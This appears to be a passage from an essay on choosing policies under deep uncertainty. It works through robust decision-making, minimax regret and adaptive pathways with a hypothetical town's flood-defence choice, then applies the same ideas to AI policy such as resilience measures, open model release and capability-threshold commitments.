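2. run each policy through a model many times, with different assumptions each time;
3. separate the runs in which a policy did badly and find out what they have in common;
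4. look for a hedge, an extra measure that would help in those runs, and test the improved policy in the same way.

Lempert and colleagues use these runs to describe the conditions under which a policy fails, which doesn't require weighting the runs. A forecaster could use the same runs, but would weight each one and report the average or the spread.

The council could vary the chance of a river flood from 0.1% to 30%. In case the engineers are wrong, it could also vary the share of the risk that the barrier removes, from a tenth to nine tenths. In every run where the barrier removes at least a fifth of the risk, it costs less than 10 million more than the best option, however likely a flood is. The barrier does badly only if it removes less than a fifth of the risk and a flood is also likely. For example, if it removes a tenth of the risk and the chance of a flood is 30%, the town can expect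 to lose 280 million with the barrier and 241 million with the warning system. The council could hedge by paying other engineers to check the design, which it might never have considered if it had argued only about the chance of a flood.

The method returns to probabilities at the end, but uses only a few. In an earlier study by Lempert and Michael Schlesinger, the choice of near-term climate policy depended mainly on how much damage climate change would do and how variable the climate would become. They could then use a break-even calculation with these two unknowns to show how likely a person would have to think drastic damage or high variability was before it made sense to abandon the robust policy.

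Water planners in California have used the method. In 2010 Lempert and David Groves reported on their work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves an area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's existing plan under many different assumptions and found that costs could become very high if three things happened together: rainfall fell substantially, climate change affected imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the region's groundwater. Many of the high-cost results disappeared if the agency could revise the plan as conditions changed. More disappeared if it also expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, and added efficiency measures and stormwater capture when it saw shortages coming.

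The share of a model's runs that end in high costs isn't a probability, and it would have been different if the researchers had included more dry futures. The list of three conditions was more useful to the agency because its staff could monitor them.

### Who chooses the range

The council's analysts had to decide which flood probabilities to include, and their choice can determine the result. If the council uses minimax regret, it compares the options' expected costs at each probability in the range.

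| Largest regret (millions) | Range of 0.1% to 30% | Range of 0.1% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140 | 10 |
| Warning system | 81 | 3 |
| Barrier | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The council should build the barrier if the range of probabilities goes up to 30%, but buy the warning system if it stops at 4%. Whoever ended the range at 4% presumably thought higher probabilities were too far-fetched to include. A critic can fairly say that, by setting that limit, the council has estimated the risk after all.

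But it is a much rougher judgment than a credence. If the range starts at 0.1%, the warning system has the smaller regret when the top of the range is below about 6.2%, and the barrier does when the top is higher. Starting the range at 0 or 0.5% instead only moves that threshold to 6.3% or 5.5%. The council therefore has to decide whether a chance of more than about 6% is worth taking seriously, but not how likely each figure in the range is or which is closest to the truth.

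Lempert and colleagues write that their approach is in many respects more subjective than predicting first, and that any critical reader should ask which models, values and strategies the analysts left out. They claim that it makes people decide explicitly "the futures to which they remain vulnerable". A council that buys the warning system, for example, has to admit that it will be poorly protected if the chance of a flood is well above 6%. It could avoid any such admission by saying only that nobody can estimate the risk.

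This is a good reply to the charge that the method hides a probability, but naming a danger doesn't justify accepting it. Residents who read that they are exposed if the chance is above 6% can still ask why the council thinks it can disregard such figures. A wider range isn't always more neutral either. It tends to favour expensive protection, because the choice then depends on the worst figures in the range, much as it does under maximin. An official who wanted the barrier could get it by insisting that the analysts include a 30% chance that nobody had any evidence for.

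The method also takes more work. Lempert and colleagues accept that predicting first is probably more useful when science can firmly limit the problem, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. For example, an insurer with good records of house fires has little reason to simulate thousands of possible futures.

### Plans with triggers

A council can choose in stages. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals. A dyke might be high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, which could come in 2060 in one scenario and 2120 in another. They then chart the possible sequences of measures and mark where they could switch from one sequence to another. Finally,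 they choose what to monitor and the readings at which they will start the next measure.

Flood planners on the Thames work in much the same way. Under a plan from 2012, England's Environment Agency monitors ten indicators of change in the estuary, including sea level and the condition of the defences. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan depended on the agency measuring for a decade and then acting on what it found, rather than on getting the date right in 2012.

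The town could install the warning system now and build the barrier only if the gauges show that the river has become more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% if the building work upstream has had little effect, and 20% if it has made the river more dangerous. In the second case, the 20% includes a 1% chance that the flood comes before the town can read the gauges and finish the barrier.

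| Expected cost (millions) | River much as before | River worse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 200 | 90 |
| Warning system only | 9 | 161 | 51 |
| Barrier now | 15 | 110 | 6 |
| Warning system now, barrier if the gauges show a change | 9 | 114 | 4 |

The adaptive plan has the smallest regret, and the council can choose it without saying how likely it is that the river has become worse. But if more than about 1.7 of the 20 points came before the barrier was up, building at once would have the smaller regret.

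A flood is a poor trigger, even leaving aside the damage it does. If the yearly chance of a flood doubled from 1% to 2%, the town would need many centuries of flood records to be confident from those alone that the chance had changed. It would do better to monitor something that changes sooner, such as the amount of paved land upstream or how high the river rises in an ordinary winter.

### Resilience to AI risks

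In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend AI policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They give priority to resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with unforeseen harms. Some of the measures they list should help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and encouragement for developers to use AI to defend their software against attack.

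Other measures, such as releasing open models and dividing oversight among several regulators, depend more on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend them, with caution, and want governments to be ready to change course.

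The earlier paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* proposed a test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. One reader wanted policies to also help if the risk is high.

For many policies, passing the first test is enough to pass the second. If a policy is worth its cost when there is no risk, and does more good as the risk rises, it is better than doing nothing at every probability. People can then adopt it without agreeing on the probability. The town's warning system would pass if the gauges also saved local farmers 1.2 million by helping them manage their fields. The barrier would fail because it wastes 10 million if there is never a flood.

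But a policy can be better than nothing and still be far from enough. If the chance of a flood is 30%, a council that buys the warning system because it passes the test, and does nothing more, can expect to lose about 80 million more than it would with the barrier. The test also rules out any precaution whose only benefit is to reduce the risk, such as fire insurance, which has no benefit if the house never burns. It is still a good way to find policies that people can agree on at once.

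A government can adopt several policies together and check whether the whole set leaves it badly exposed at any probability in the range. Requiring each policy to do well at both ends would be too strict, since neither the barrier nor the warning system would pass. For AI, analysts could ask what whistleblower protection, incident reports and better software security would achieve if the chance of catastrophe were 10%. They might achieve a lot. Analysts could also treat Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would raise the risk as another uncertain assumption, as the council did with the quality of its barrier, and look for the conditions under which restrictions would do more harm than good.

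The hardest cases are policies that help if the risk is low and do harm if it is high. Releasing open models may be an example. It spreads the benefits of AI and lets outsiders study it if the risk is low, but may give dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them if the risk is high. Being ready to change course helps little, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government could release models in stages, but it would still have to decide how much risk justified holding one back.

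The 2004 essay on climate policy could draw on simulation models that connect policies with results. Nobody has a comparable model of AI, so an analyst who simulated a thousand futures would mostly be varying guesses. The first and third steps are still possible without a computer. A government could list its policies and ask critics of each one to describe when that policy would fail.

AI policy has developed triggers further. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described if-then commitments, under which a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds work this way. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks and how they reduce those risks. It also requires a state department to recommend updates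 to the law's main definitions every year.

Under that law, however, the developers choose their own thresholds, as if the builders upstream decided which gauge readings should concern the town. Governments also need to prepare their response in advance. The barrier takes time to build, so the council needs enough notice from the gauges. Similarly, legislators who wait for a model to cross a threshold before drafting a law may need years to pass it.
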